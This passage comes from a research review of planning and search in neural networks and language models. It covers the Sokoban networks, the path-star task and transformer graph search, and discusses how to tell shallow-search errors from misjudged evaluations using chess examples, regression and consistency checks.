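| Failed before, now solved | 6.87% |
| Solved before, now failed | 2.23% |
| Solved both times, with a higher score | 18.98% |
| Solved both times, with the same score | 50.16% |
| Solved both times, with a lower score | 5.26% |
| Failed both times | 16.50% |

With the extra steps, the network solved 29% of the levels it had failed and failed 3% of the levels it had solved. Many of the failures that the extra steps fixed came from acting too soon. In those levels, the network without extra steps put its first box on a target about four moves too early. In one level, it moved a box so that a second box was cut off from its target. With the extra steps, it pushed the boxes in a different order and left room for both.

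The longer a level's shortest solution, the more extra steps it tended to need. These errors resemble those of a search that stops too soon, because the network commits to a move before its plan covers the consequence, and more computation corrects the mistake. But the number of extra steps a level needed was unrelated to the number of positions that A*, a conventional search algorithm, examined to solve it.

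The network had also learned to gain time to improve its plan. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, mostly near the start of a level, although every step lowered its score. Giving it six extra computation steps before it moved removed about 75% of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced circles with the same number of idle steps, the network followed its original path for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels. An investigator who saw only the moves would mistake most of these circles for errors.

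### Failures that extra steps leave in place

More time does not always help. The network's success rate fell slightly when it was given more than 16 extra steps, and the network solved one level with up to 16 extra steps but failed it with 32 or more.

In another level, two boxes compete for the same target. The network pushes one box onto the target, removes it, pushes the other one on, and repeats this indefinitely. It runs again before every move, so it has plenty of computing time. It fails because it doesn't coordinate its plans for the two boxes.

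A third kind of failure depends on distance. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network to larger boards by replacing its final layers, then tested it on long zigzag corridors that required few choices. It solved every corridor level up to 15×15 squares and none from 16×16 upwards, however many extra steps it had. Extra steps would have helped if the search had merely run out of time, so that can't explain the failure, even though such a sharp limit looks like a search horizon.

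Later work on the same network suggests that its original limit was on how long a plan it could maintain. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found the weights that lengthen a planned route and multiplied them by 1.4. The network then solved a level of 40×40 squares, because it could keep longer routes stable.

### Plans inside the Sokoban network

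Two groups looked for these plans in the network's activations. Bush and colleagues, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict the direction in which the network would next push a box off each square. Together the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, which matched the network's later moves more closely after extra steps. During training, the network began to benefit from extra steps at about the time these routes appeared in its activations.

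Bush and colleagues then changed the network's plans. They built levels with a short and a long route, and altered the activations to mark the short route as unused and the long one as the one to take. When they did this in the last layer, the network walked the long route in 98.8% of levels, compared with 27.8% after random changes of the same size. When it had to push a box along the route, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

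The network could also revise a plan during a level. It found another route when the researchers added a wall across its planned one, but it sometimes kept its old route when they removed a wall and opened a shorter one. Bush and colleagues suggest that it may treat some routes as finished and stop looking for improvements.

Taufeeque and colleagues traced how the network builds the routes. Some channels each stand for one direction of movement. A high value on a square means a box or the player will leave that square in that direction. The network's weights extend a route square by square, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. If a route hits a wall, a negative value appears at the blocked end. The same weights carry this value back along the route, erasing the route so another can take its place. When two routes compete, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

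Erasing the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold routes reduced the network's success rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 route channels chosen at random reduced it by 41.3%.

Whether this counts as search is disputed. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value, because they could find no separate value for each plan. The 2025 paper treats the strength of a route's activation as a kind of value, and presents the network as an example of the learned optimizers Hubinger and colleagues described. But the activations don't represent the penalty for each step, which is part of the training reward. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route connects a box to a target first. It clearly looks ahead and discards routes that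 fail, but it is less clear that it explicitly represents an objective, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires.

### A shortcut that leaves the first choice to chance

The Sokoban network learned to plan from rewards. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word, and this can prevent a network from learning to look ahead even when the task is easy. Bachmann and Nagarajan showed this with the *path-star* task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024). Several paths of equal length lead away from a central start node, and one of them ends at the goal. The network receives the start, the goal and a shuffled list of the connections, and has to write out the path from start to goal.

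Only the first step requires a choice, because each path then continues without branching. The easiest solution is to start at the goal, trace the path back to the centre and write it out in reverse.

During training, however, the network is given the correct path up to the token it has to predict. From the second step onwards, it can find the next node by looking up the connection from the previous one, without using the goal's location. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

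The shortcut makes the first step much harder to learn. Suppose that tracing the path back takes l operations, and that the network could learn any of c candidate operations at each stage. Once the shortcut predicts all the later nodes, only the first node provides any pressure to learn the right combination out of

c^l

possibilities. A combination with a single wrong operation predicts the first node no better than one in which every operation is wrong, so training can't improve the network gradually. With ten candidates and five stages, there are 100,000 combinations.

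Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks on 200,000 graphs until the networks made no errors on them. On new graphs of the same shape with d paths, the networks chose the right path about 1/d of the time, the rate expected from random guessing. When placed on a random path, they nearly always followed it to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Both Transformers and Mamba, which has a different architecture, failed in this way. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports the same pattern in a later experiment, where accuracy on the first node rose for the training graphs but stayed at chance for new ones.

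The networks were capable of the task, since they learned it when Bachmann and Nagarajan trained them to write the path backwards from the goal. Hiding the correct path during training, so that the network had to predict all the nodes from the graph alone, also worked on some of the easier graphs.

*Thinking into the Future* (2026) describes a related remedy, which trains extra internal steps in a network to anticipate later parts of the answer before the network writes the next token. With this training, a two-layer transformer solved 35% of 9×9 Sudoku puzzles, up from 12.5%. The gain was larger than that from extra computation alone.

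On path-star graphs, the networks' error rate depends on the number of paths, and the mistake always comes at the first step. These errors don't look like those of a shallow search, which would solve graphs with short paths and fail on those with long ones. Someone who scored the networks on each token, given the correct path so far, would still find them right at nearly every step.

### Search with a controlled look-ahead

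Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, tested whether a transformer can learn to search when shortcuts don't work. Each puzzle is a graph with one-way connections and no loops. The network has to name the next node on a path from a start to a goal. If P is the path to the goal and the S_i are the other paths that leave the start, the look-ahead the puzzle requires is

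L = min(|P|, max |S_i|)

where the bars stand for the length of a path. A player can find the answer by following the right path to the goal or by following all the others to their ends, and L is the smaller of these two distances. If the goal is ten steps away but every wrong path stops after two, the puzzle needs a look-ahead of only two. The length of a solution can therefore greatly exaggerate how far ahead a player has to look.

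Saparov and colleagues trained the same six-layer transformer on different mixtures of graphs. In graphs with random connections, the look-ahead is usually one or two, and larger values are exponentially rarer. A network trained on these graphs had low accuracy at a look-ahead of five, even though its training had included such cases. A network trained on a mixture in which every look-ahead up to 20 was equally common was almost perfect at all of these distances.

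The first network's errors at five steps therefore came from its training examples, not from a limit of the architecture. Rarity, which was hard to separate from depth in the chess endgames, is a likely reason. The comparison doesn't isolate rarity completely, because Saparov and colleagues also designed the balanced graphs to make simple shortcuts useless.

Another network, trained on a balanced mixture that stopped at a look-ahead of 12, could also solve puzzles with a look-ahead of 13 or 14, but not beyond. The same architecture reached 20 when its training went up to 20, so the architecture did not set this limit, though the limit could easily be mistaken for the horizon of a fixed-depth search.

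The trained networks did search, and a single layer could cover several steps. For every node, the network stores the set of nodes reachable from that node. Each layer merges this set with the set stored for a node at its edge. If node 1 reaches node 3, and node 3 reaches node 5, the network records that node 1 reaches node 5. The distance can double in each layer, so k layers could cover up to 2^k steps. The networks often merged smaller sets than they could have, because they had more layers than their training puzzles required. Saparov and colleagues think this explains why the network trained on look-ahead distances up to 12 could handle only slightly longer ones.

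*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a mathematical construction with the same kind of growth. For any k of at least 3, it specifies a transformer with k layers that can look ahead

1 + 2^(k−3)

steps. Six layers give 9 steps, and eight give 33. These figures are guarantees and not upper limits, since Saparov and colleagues' six-layer network reached 20. In a network of this kind, an added layer could roughly double the distance at which errors begin, whereas an extra ply of conventional search adds only one.

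Larger graphs were a separate problem. The share of training runs in which an eight-layer network learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger networks did not reliably need less training to learn the task. Networks that wrote out their search step by step needed fewer layers, but they still became harder to train as the graphs grew.

Saparov and colleagues concluded that making transformers larger would not by itself produce robust search. They tested only small networks trained from scratch and acknowledged that much larger ones might behave differently.

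### Long solutions and hard choices

Language models that write out their reasoning before answering can, in principle, search for as long as their token limit allows. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested several such models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four kinds of puzzle of adjustable size. In every puzzle, accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their token limits. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a basic limit in how the models reason.

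One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. Another was a river crossing for pairs of actors and agents, in which no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Three pairs can cross in a two-person boat in 11 trips, compared with 127 moves for seven disks.

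The two puzzles are difficult for different reasons. A simple rule gives every move in the Tower of Hanoi, so a long solution tests mainly whether a model can apply the rule without a mistake. A model with an independent 0.1% chance of error on each move would solve 77% of puzzles with 8 disks, 36% with 10 and less than 2% with 12. Its accuracy would collapse even though it never had to look ahead. The river crossing is difficult because a player has to find the few trips that break no rule and still lead to a solution.

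*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes this distinction and uses it to explain why a model might execute more than 100 Hanoi moves and still struggle with a shorter planning problem. An early mistake in a short puzzle can't come from small errors building up over hundreds of moves. But the Tower of Hanoi is also a standard programming exercise, and a model has probably seen its solution many times. The two puzzles therefore differ in familiarity as well as in length and difficulty of choice.

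The *Comment* also objects to the requirement that models write out every move. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, and Shojaee and colleagues allowed 64,000 tokens, which is fewer than two per move. When the *Comment* instead asked several models for a program that prints the solution, they wrote one with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. This shows that the models could state the procedure, but not that they could carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues also reported that the collapse occurs well below the token limit, so the limit can't directly explain it.

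*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for every puzzle with more than three pairs, but at most five pairs can cross in a boat that size. A model's failure on a puzzle with six or more pairs is therefore not evidence of a reasoning error. This objection doesn't apply to failures with five pairs or fewer.

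A correct answer doesn't always mean that a model followed an exact procedure. Nikankin and colleagues found that models can solve arithmetic problems with a "bag of heuristics". One neuron they analysed favours results between 4 and 6 and results that contain the digit pattern 005. A model built from such rules could do well on problems of familiar sizes and fail on others, and no fixed search depth would explain where the failures begin.

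### Current models on sliding puzzles

The strongest models of late 2026 no longer collapse on puzzles of this kind. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, Cheng and Ling (2026) tested seven models on 4×4 boards, where the player uses a single gap to slide numbered tiles into order. Each model had to give its whole plan in one response, without tools or feedback. Cheng and Ling knew the length of the shortest solution to every board. In the table, extra moves are the average number of moves beyond the shortest solution, counting only successful plans.

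| Model | Solved, 10 to 40 moves | Extra moves | Solved, 50 or 60 moves | Extra moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 8 | 100% | 71 |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 10 | 100% | 80 |
| Opus 5.5 | 100% | 13 | 100% | 99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 28 | 64.2% | 182 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2% | 31 | 67.1% | 189 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 19 | 10.0% | 130 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 20 | 11.7% | 145 |

The top three models solved every board in all three attempts, but their plans became less efficient as the boards got harder. Astra's successful plans for the longest boards took more than twice as many moves as necessary. A test that counted only solved puzzles would have missed this loss of efficiency. The weaker models failed more often on longer puzzles. As the number of moves required rose from 10 to 40, the share of Haiku 4.5's legal plans that reached the goal fell from 80.4% to 31.9%. The boards that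 needed 50 or 60 moves also had more blocked squares, so length may not account for the whole drop between the two sets.

These results measure how well a model can build a long plan, not how far ahead it must look to choose a move. Cheng and Ling used only boards with a shortest solution in which every move brings a tile closer to its final square. The player never has to move a tile away from its place and bring it back, which is one of the main reasons such puzzles normally require foresight. Cheng and Ling also did not count the tokens the models used, so a model may have reached its plan after a long written search or a short one.

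They also didn't vary how familiar the puzzles were. Saparov and colleagues generated all the training graphs themselves, so they could compare networks that had seen a given look-ahead often with networks that had seen it rarely. Outside researchers can't control what a commercial language model is trained on, and usually can't find out how many sliding puzzles were in its training data.

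## Tests that separate the three sources

An investigator who can alter the position or the player can look for the cause of a wrong move by changing one thing at a time and seeing which change corrects it. The correction shows which fault caused the move, provided that the same change would not also correct a different fault.

### One wrong move, three players

Suppose a player is choosing between two moves. Move A captures a pawn on ply 1 and creates a passed pawn, one that no enemy pawn can stop from promoting, but it lets the opponent win a rook by force on ply 4. Move B is quiet and keeps material level. The passed pawn turns out to add nothing, so A is worth 1 − 5 = −4 points and B is worth 0.

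Three players all choose move A. S searches three plies and counts material. E searches six plies but adds 4.5 points for a passed pawn. P does not search, but captures whenever it can and otherwise plays B.

Let d be the depth of the search, r the ply on which the rook falls, and g the bonus for the passed pawn. S and E then score A as

1 − 5·[d ≥ r] + g

where the bracket equals 1 if the search reaches the loss of the rook and 0 if it doesn't. For S, the score is 1 − 0 + 0 = 1. For E, it is 1 − 5 + 4.5 = 0.5. Both scores beat B's zero.

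The table shows what each player does after a single change, with the score of A in brackets.

| Change | S | E | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A (+1) | A (+0.5) | A |
| The rook falls on ply 2 | B (−4) | A (+0.5) | A |
| Two more plies of search | B (−4) | A (+0.5) | A |
| No bonus for the passed pawn | A (+1) | B (−4) | A |
| A wins the pawn on ply 3 | A (+1) | A (+0.5) | B |

A still loses 4 points after every change, so B remains the right move. Bringing the loss forward corrects only S. Deepening the search also corrects only S, since P doesn't search. Removing the bonus corrects only E. An investigator without access to E's code could get the same result by adding an enemy pawn that stops the passed pawn. Delaying the capture corrects only P, because A is then a quiet move.

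An overall error rate would not distinguish these players. Suppose eight positions cover every combination of three features: whether the rook is lost on ply 2 or ply 4, whether the pawn is passed, and whether the capture comes on ply 1 or ply 3. S errs in the four positions with the late loss, E in the four with the passed pawn, and P in the four with the immediate capture, so each is wrong half the time, but on a different set of positions. If every late loss in the collection came with an immediate capture, and every early loss with a delayed one, S and P would make exactly the same errors.

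### From one position to many

Real positions don't come in matched sets of eight, so an investigator has to separate the influences statistically. A logistic regression does this by modelling the odds of an error, p/(1 − p), where p is its probability:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β_D·D + β_N·N + β_R·R + β_F·F + β_M·M

D is the decision depth in plies. N is the number of times the search budget has doubled from some starting value. R measures how rare a type of position is in training, and rises by 1 each time its frequency halves. F is 1 if the position has a suspect surface feature, such as an available capture, and 0 otherwise. M adjusts for the number of legal moves that are wrong.

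The last term comes from a simple model that Anderson and colleagues fitted to human play. Suppose a player is c times as likely to choose any given right move as any given wrong one. With x wrong moves and y right ones, the probability of an error is x/(cy + x), which gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(x/y) − ln c

So M is ln(x/y), its coefficient should be about 1, and β₀ captures the player's skill. The best-fitting c was about 15 for amateurs playing fast games online and about 100 for the world's strongest tournament players. With one right move out of 30, the model predicts that the amateurs err 66% of the time and the top players 22%. With 15 right moves out of 30, the rates are 6% and 1%. If deep positions also tend to offer more wrong moves, a regression without M would attribute an effect of M to depth.

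Each coefficient gives the effect of one influence with the others held fixed. If β_D is 0.1, each extra ply multiplies the odds of an error by 1.11, and ten plies multiply them by 2.7. A negative β_N means more search helps. The ratio −β_N/β_D is the number of plies that one doubling of the budget makes up for. For a search that examines every line, this should be about half a ply, because by Berliner's estimate two more plies took 20 times as long. If the errors come from a misjudged feature, both coefficients should be close to zero and β_F should be large.

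| Source of the errors | Greater decision depth | More search | Rarer positions | Misleading feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search stops too soon | More errors beyond its reach | Fewer errors, starting deeper | No separate effect | Matters only if it allows delaying moves |
| Evaluation misjudges a feature | Little effect | Little effect until the search gets past the feature | More errors if the evaluation is learned | More errors when the feature is present where lines end |
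| Policy misapplies a rule | Little effect | Adding an outside search may help | More errors | More errors when the feature is on the present board |
| Policy imitates a shallow search | More errors beyond its teacher's reach | Adding an outside search may help | More errors | Depends on what the teacher missed |

S makes no errors of this kind when the loss comes by ply 3 and always errs when it comes later. A regression with a linear term for depth would smooth that step into a slope, so an investigator should plot the error rate at each depth before fitting one. The horizon effect proper also requires delaying moves, so the regression should include their number and let it interact with depth.

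The investigator must also set the search budget instead of letting the player choose it. Anderson and colleagues found that people who spent longer on a move made more errors, even in the same position. This is presumably because people think longer when they don't know what to play. A regression on budgets the players chose could therefore give β_N the wrong sign.

Anderson and colleagues found a few common endgame positions in which higher-rated players erred more often than lower-rated ones, even though the player to move had a forced win. A rule that players learn as they improve could cause this, but the researchers don't explain it.

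### Checks without a known answer

The regression requires knowing which moves were errors, and no tablebase covers a full board. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, avoided the problem by comparing positions that must have the same value. If a program scores them differently, at least one score is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

Four checks tested whether Leela, searching with 400 visits, values positions consistently. Its values run from −1 to +1. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling rights should not change the value, and exchanging the two sides' positions and the player to move should not change it either. When a player has only one legal move, the value should be the same before and after it. The value should also stay nearly the same after the move Leela recommends.

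| Check | Positions | Scores differ by over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides exchanged | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The rotation figures are not directly comparable with the others, which come from master games. They come from artificial eight-piece positions, and each is the largest difference across seven transformed boards. Large differences were rare but could be serious. In one game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended Re8. After that move, its estimate was 0% because White could force mate.

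The type of check determines whether such a failure points to the search or to the evaluation. Suppose a search examines every line to d plies, and its evaluation gives any board and its mirror image the same score. Mirrored boards then score the same at depth zero. If they score the same at one depth, they also do at the next, because the search takes the best of the same set of values, so this search can never fail a mirror check.

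A program that searches to a fixed depth d can fail a forced-move check. After the forced move, it searches d plies again, which reaches d + 1 plies from the original position. The check therefore compares V_d(s) with V_(d+1)(s), and a loss just past the horizon appears as an inconsistency. The recommended-move check works the same way. S scores A at +1 before playing it, but its next three-ply search reaches the loss of the rook and gives −4. E gives +0.5 both times and passes.

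E would pass the mirror check too, as long as its bonus is the same for both sides, because its error would be consistent. A rotated ring of Go stones is still a ring, so a program that misjudged it equally in every orientation would also pass.

More search made Leela more consistent. The share of recommended moves that changed the score by over 0.25 fell from 11.2% with one visit to 0.5% with 100 and 0.03% with 3,200. From 100 visits upwards, each doubling removed a little over 40% of these failures (β_N of about −0.56). The improvement doesn't show what caused the failures, because extra search can overcome both horizon effects and misjudged positions.

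Leela's good result when the sides were exchanged may have little to do with learning. Programs modelled on AlphaZero describe the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, so the exchange barely alters the network's input. Stockfish did much worse, with scores that differed by over 0.05 in 25.0% of positions with its neural evaluation and in 16.4% with its older handcrafted one. Fluri and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly with Leela's, because Stockfish reports a certain win as soon as its advantage is large enough.

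Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025), traced many of Stockfish's inconsistent scores to the order in which it considers moves. An earlier study had attributed the inconsistencies to faults in the program. In one position from a Magnus Carlsen game, a 20-ply search put White ahead by 0.66 pawns on the original board and Black ahead by 2.17 on the mirrored one. At 19 and 21 plies, the two scores were close enough to pass the test. In all 200 realistic positions that the researchers searched for longer, the differences disappeared beyond some depth.

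Mirroring a board changes the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves. Martin and colleagues altered the program to use matching orders on both boards. At 10 plies, this eliminated 95.4% of the differences in random positions and 64.45% in positions from Lichess games. At 20 plies, it eliminated only 10.0% in random positions and 4.94% in Lichess positions, though about half of the differences shrank to less than 0.4. Most of the largest gaps arose because the search found a mate on only one of the two boards.

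Martin and colleagues attribute the effect to alpha–beta pruning, which skips moves that can't affect the result, but plain alpha–beta returns the same score whatever order the moves are searched in. The differences more likely come from the riskier shortcuts that Stockfish adds, such as searching moves late in the list less deeply. Martin and colleagues don't consider the behaviour a bug, since forcing a consistent order would slow the program without making it stronger. At least one of the two scores is still wrong, but a failed mirror check on a selective search is not evidence of a faulty evaluation.

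Language models fail such checks for a different reason. Hu, Cao and colleagues (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2025) asked six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to score chess positions and their 180° rotations. No model scored the two versions within three pawns of each other in more than 10.6% of the 500 pairs, and the models often called the rotated position illegal. Rotation renames every occupied square without changing the game, so these answers depended on how the position was written.

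### Horizon errors without a search

A fourth player, I, is trained to imitate S until it makes the same choices in a single pass. Both play B when the rook falls on ply 2 and A when it falls on ply 4. Removing the bonus or delaying the capture makes no difference to either. The only test in the table that separates them is adding two plies of search, which an investigator can't do to I. A player's errors can therefore rise sharply at a certain depth because it has learned to copy another player's horizon.

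Policies absorb what a search does during training. In *When Search Teaches Style*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Go and on Gomoku, in which players try to get five stones in a row. During some training runs, a handwritten rule steered the search towards urgent moves such as blocking a line of stones. The network never received the rule's output. In tests with the rule switched off and 32 visits, programs trained with the rule found the necessary defence in 26.3% of Gomoku positions, compared with 13.8% for programs trained without it. In Go, the figures were 33.8% and 0.6%.

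The programs had learned particular patterns more than a general skill. In a separate comparison, the training improved performance by 17.3 percentage points on new examples of familiar patterns but only 1.3 on patterns of a new kind. This suggests a way to tell I from S. A real three-ply search stops at three plies in any position, whereas an imitation should stop resembling the search in unfamiliar positions. Li and colleagues studied a useful habit rather than an error, but a network would learn both through the same training targets.

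A training search can supply bad targets. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes a chess position in which Rd1 keeps the game level. A search limited to five nodes chose d6 instead, because the network scored the resulting position at 0.004 when its true value was about −0.82. The paper's method is designed to find such positions so that the next round of training is more likely to correct the network's scores for them. A policy that learns from a fixed teacher cannot be corrected this way.

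With a strong teacher, inheritance may explain few of the student's mistakes. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), the later version of the paper by Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues on chess without search, compares their largest network with the Stockfish search that labelled its training data. With 50 milliseconds for each legal move, Stockfish failed about 20 of 10,000 puzzles (99.8% solved), while the network failed about 460 (95.4% solved). Even if the network inherited all 20 of Stockfish's failures, at least 95% of its failures were not inherited. Sandmann and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the solutions that Leela's last layer overrides, because the training search finds nearly all of them.

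Both results may understate inheritance, because Lichess makes its puzzles from Stockfish's analysis. A position that Stockfish can't solve is unlikely to become a puzzle.

An imitator can also make mistakes its teacher never made. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) describes two reasons. The search's visit counts are only an approximate guide to the best move for a player that won't search afterwards. The training games were also played by a program that was searching, so a weaker player without search soon reaches positions that those games seldom contained.

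Miłosz and colleagues tested a Leela network without search on forced-mate puzzles, in which it had to choose a move that kept the mate at every turn. The last column is an estimate of its accuracy on the first move alone. It assumes that after a correct first move, the rest is as hard as a typical puzzle one move shorter.

| Mate in | Plies | Whole line solved | Estimated accuracy on the first move |
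|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.94% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 98.82% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 5 | 92.58% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 7 | 77.16% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 9 | 58.01% | 75.2% |

Longer lines offer more chances to go wrong, but that explains only part of the decline, because estimated accuracy on the first move also falls by about 25 percentage points. The program ran no search, so its own search can't have run out of depth, although the errors look similar from outside. The decline could come from an inherited horizon, a limit on the network's internal look-ahead, or a shortage of long mates in its training.

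### Layers, rarity and mixed faults

The number of layers could impose such a limit by itself. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports that this Leela network has 15 layers. Because it is a transformer, information can cross the whole board in one layer, but the network can't complete a calculation that needs more than 15 steps in sequence. Errors would then increase with the depth of the calculation even if training had covered every depth equally.

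Part of the decline has a cause other than the number of layers. Miłosz and colleagues trained the same 15-layer network for 2,000 more steps on games it played against itself without search, and its accuracy on mates in four rose from 77.2% to 81.4%. In 71% of the original network's failures on their 100,000 ordinary puzzles, it had ranked the right move second, so it was usually close. A proper test of the limit would vary the number of layers while keeping the training the same, then vary the training while keeping the number of layers the same.

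If depth (D) and rarity (R) were perfectly correlated, no amount of data would show which of them mattered. The collection therefore has to include common positions with long solutions and rare positions with short ones, like those in the tablebase counts for Leela's policy.

R also has to measure how often a position came up in training. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* could count this exactly in noughts and crosses. AlphaZero's value errors were largest in positions it had rarely or never visited. Ordinary training left very large errors in about 4% of all legal positions, but these disappeared when training games started from random positions. No game of noughts and crosses lasts more than nine plies, so distance could have had little effect.

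In the same study, a Connect Four program played its least favoured moves for 100,000 games. These games uncovered 52,768 different positions near the end of the game that the value network badly misjudged. A few plies of search would often settle such positions, so tests of the complete program can miss a fault that tests of the network alone would find.

Testing one change at a time can also miss a combination of faults. A fifth player, M, has both S's three-ply search and E's bonus of 4.5. It scores A at 1 + 4.5 = 5.5. With two more plies of search the score drops to 0.5, and without the bonus it drops to 1, so M still plays A after either change. Making both changes lowers the score to −4 and corrects the move. An investigator who tried them separately would wrongly conclude that neither the search nor the evaluation was at fault. Across the eight positions M errs in six, and the late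 loss matters only when there is no passed pawn. A regression can represent this with an interaction term, the product of D and F, but needs enough positions of each combination to estimate it.

Testing the parts of a program separately is better where possible. Leela can play its policy's top move, play the move that leads to the position its value network rates highest, or run a full search. Comparing the three on the same positions shows what each part adds.

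### Positions chosen because a player failed

Suppose a program errs at random in 10% of 1,000 equally hard positions. An investigator collects the 100 failures, doubles the search budget and finds that the program now gets 90 of them right. The larger budget may not have helped, because a repeat test with the old budget would also correct about 90 failures, while about 90 new errors would appear among the other 900 positions. The investigator could discover this only by retesting the successes as well as the failures. Taufeeque and colleagues avoided the problem in Sokoban by testing extra steps on solved levels as well as failed ones.

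Choosing positions by outcome does less harm if the investigator knows the sampling rates. Anderson and colleagues reduced 6.6 million human moves to a sample of 600,000, half of them errors. If they kept every error, then about 4.5% of the original moves were errors, and they kept one correct move in 21. In a logistic regression, this sampling would raise the intercept β₀ by ln 21, or about 3, and leave the other coefficients unchanged. There is no such simple correction for filters based on a second player's mistakes. Jenner and colleagues' filter removed the puzzles that a weak network could solve, including many of the positions in which simple rules work.

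A search for failures also gives a poor estimate of how common they are. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and recombined boards to make Leela's scores for a position and its rotation as different as possible. When Leela used 1,600 visits, the algorithm found up to nine times as many of the more extreme differences as random sampling. But only about 9% of its boards had a difference above 0.05, compared with 15.0% under random sampling. Neither method measures how often these differences occur in ordinary games.

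Leaving out unanswered questions can have a similar effect. In the rotation test on language models, some models refused so many positions that averaging only the pairs with two usable scores would have covered as few as 32 of the 500 pairs.

Even a large, carefully scored set of puzzles can misrepresent a player's strength. Every puzzle has a winning move to find, while most positions in a game do not. Miłosz and colleagues trained one copy of the Leela network only on puzzles. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, the largest gain of any version they tested. In games against the original network, the puzzle-trained copy won 169, drew 101 and lost 730.

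The tests also need positions where the competing explanations predict different moves. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) compares models of how people play unfamiliar games. A model with a search depth of one predicted people's moves slightly better than one with a depth of three. The difference largely disappeared near the end of a game, so late positions alone could not have distinguished the two models.

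How researchers measure search depth can also affect a comparison. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reports considerably shallower search in language models than the four to six plies that earlier work inferred for people in the same game. The models' figures come from their written reasoning, which may omit some of what determines the move.

An investigator can avoid several of these problems by choosing the positions before seeing how the player does. The investigator first works out what S, E, P and I would each play in a large set of candidate positions, then keeps the positions where their choices differ. The player then has to agree with some of these choices and disagree with others, and its failures haven't influenced which positions were selected.
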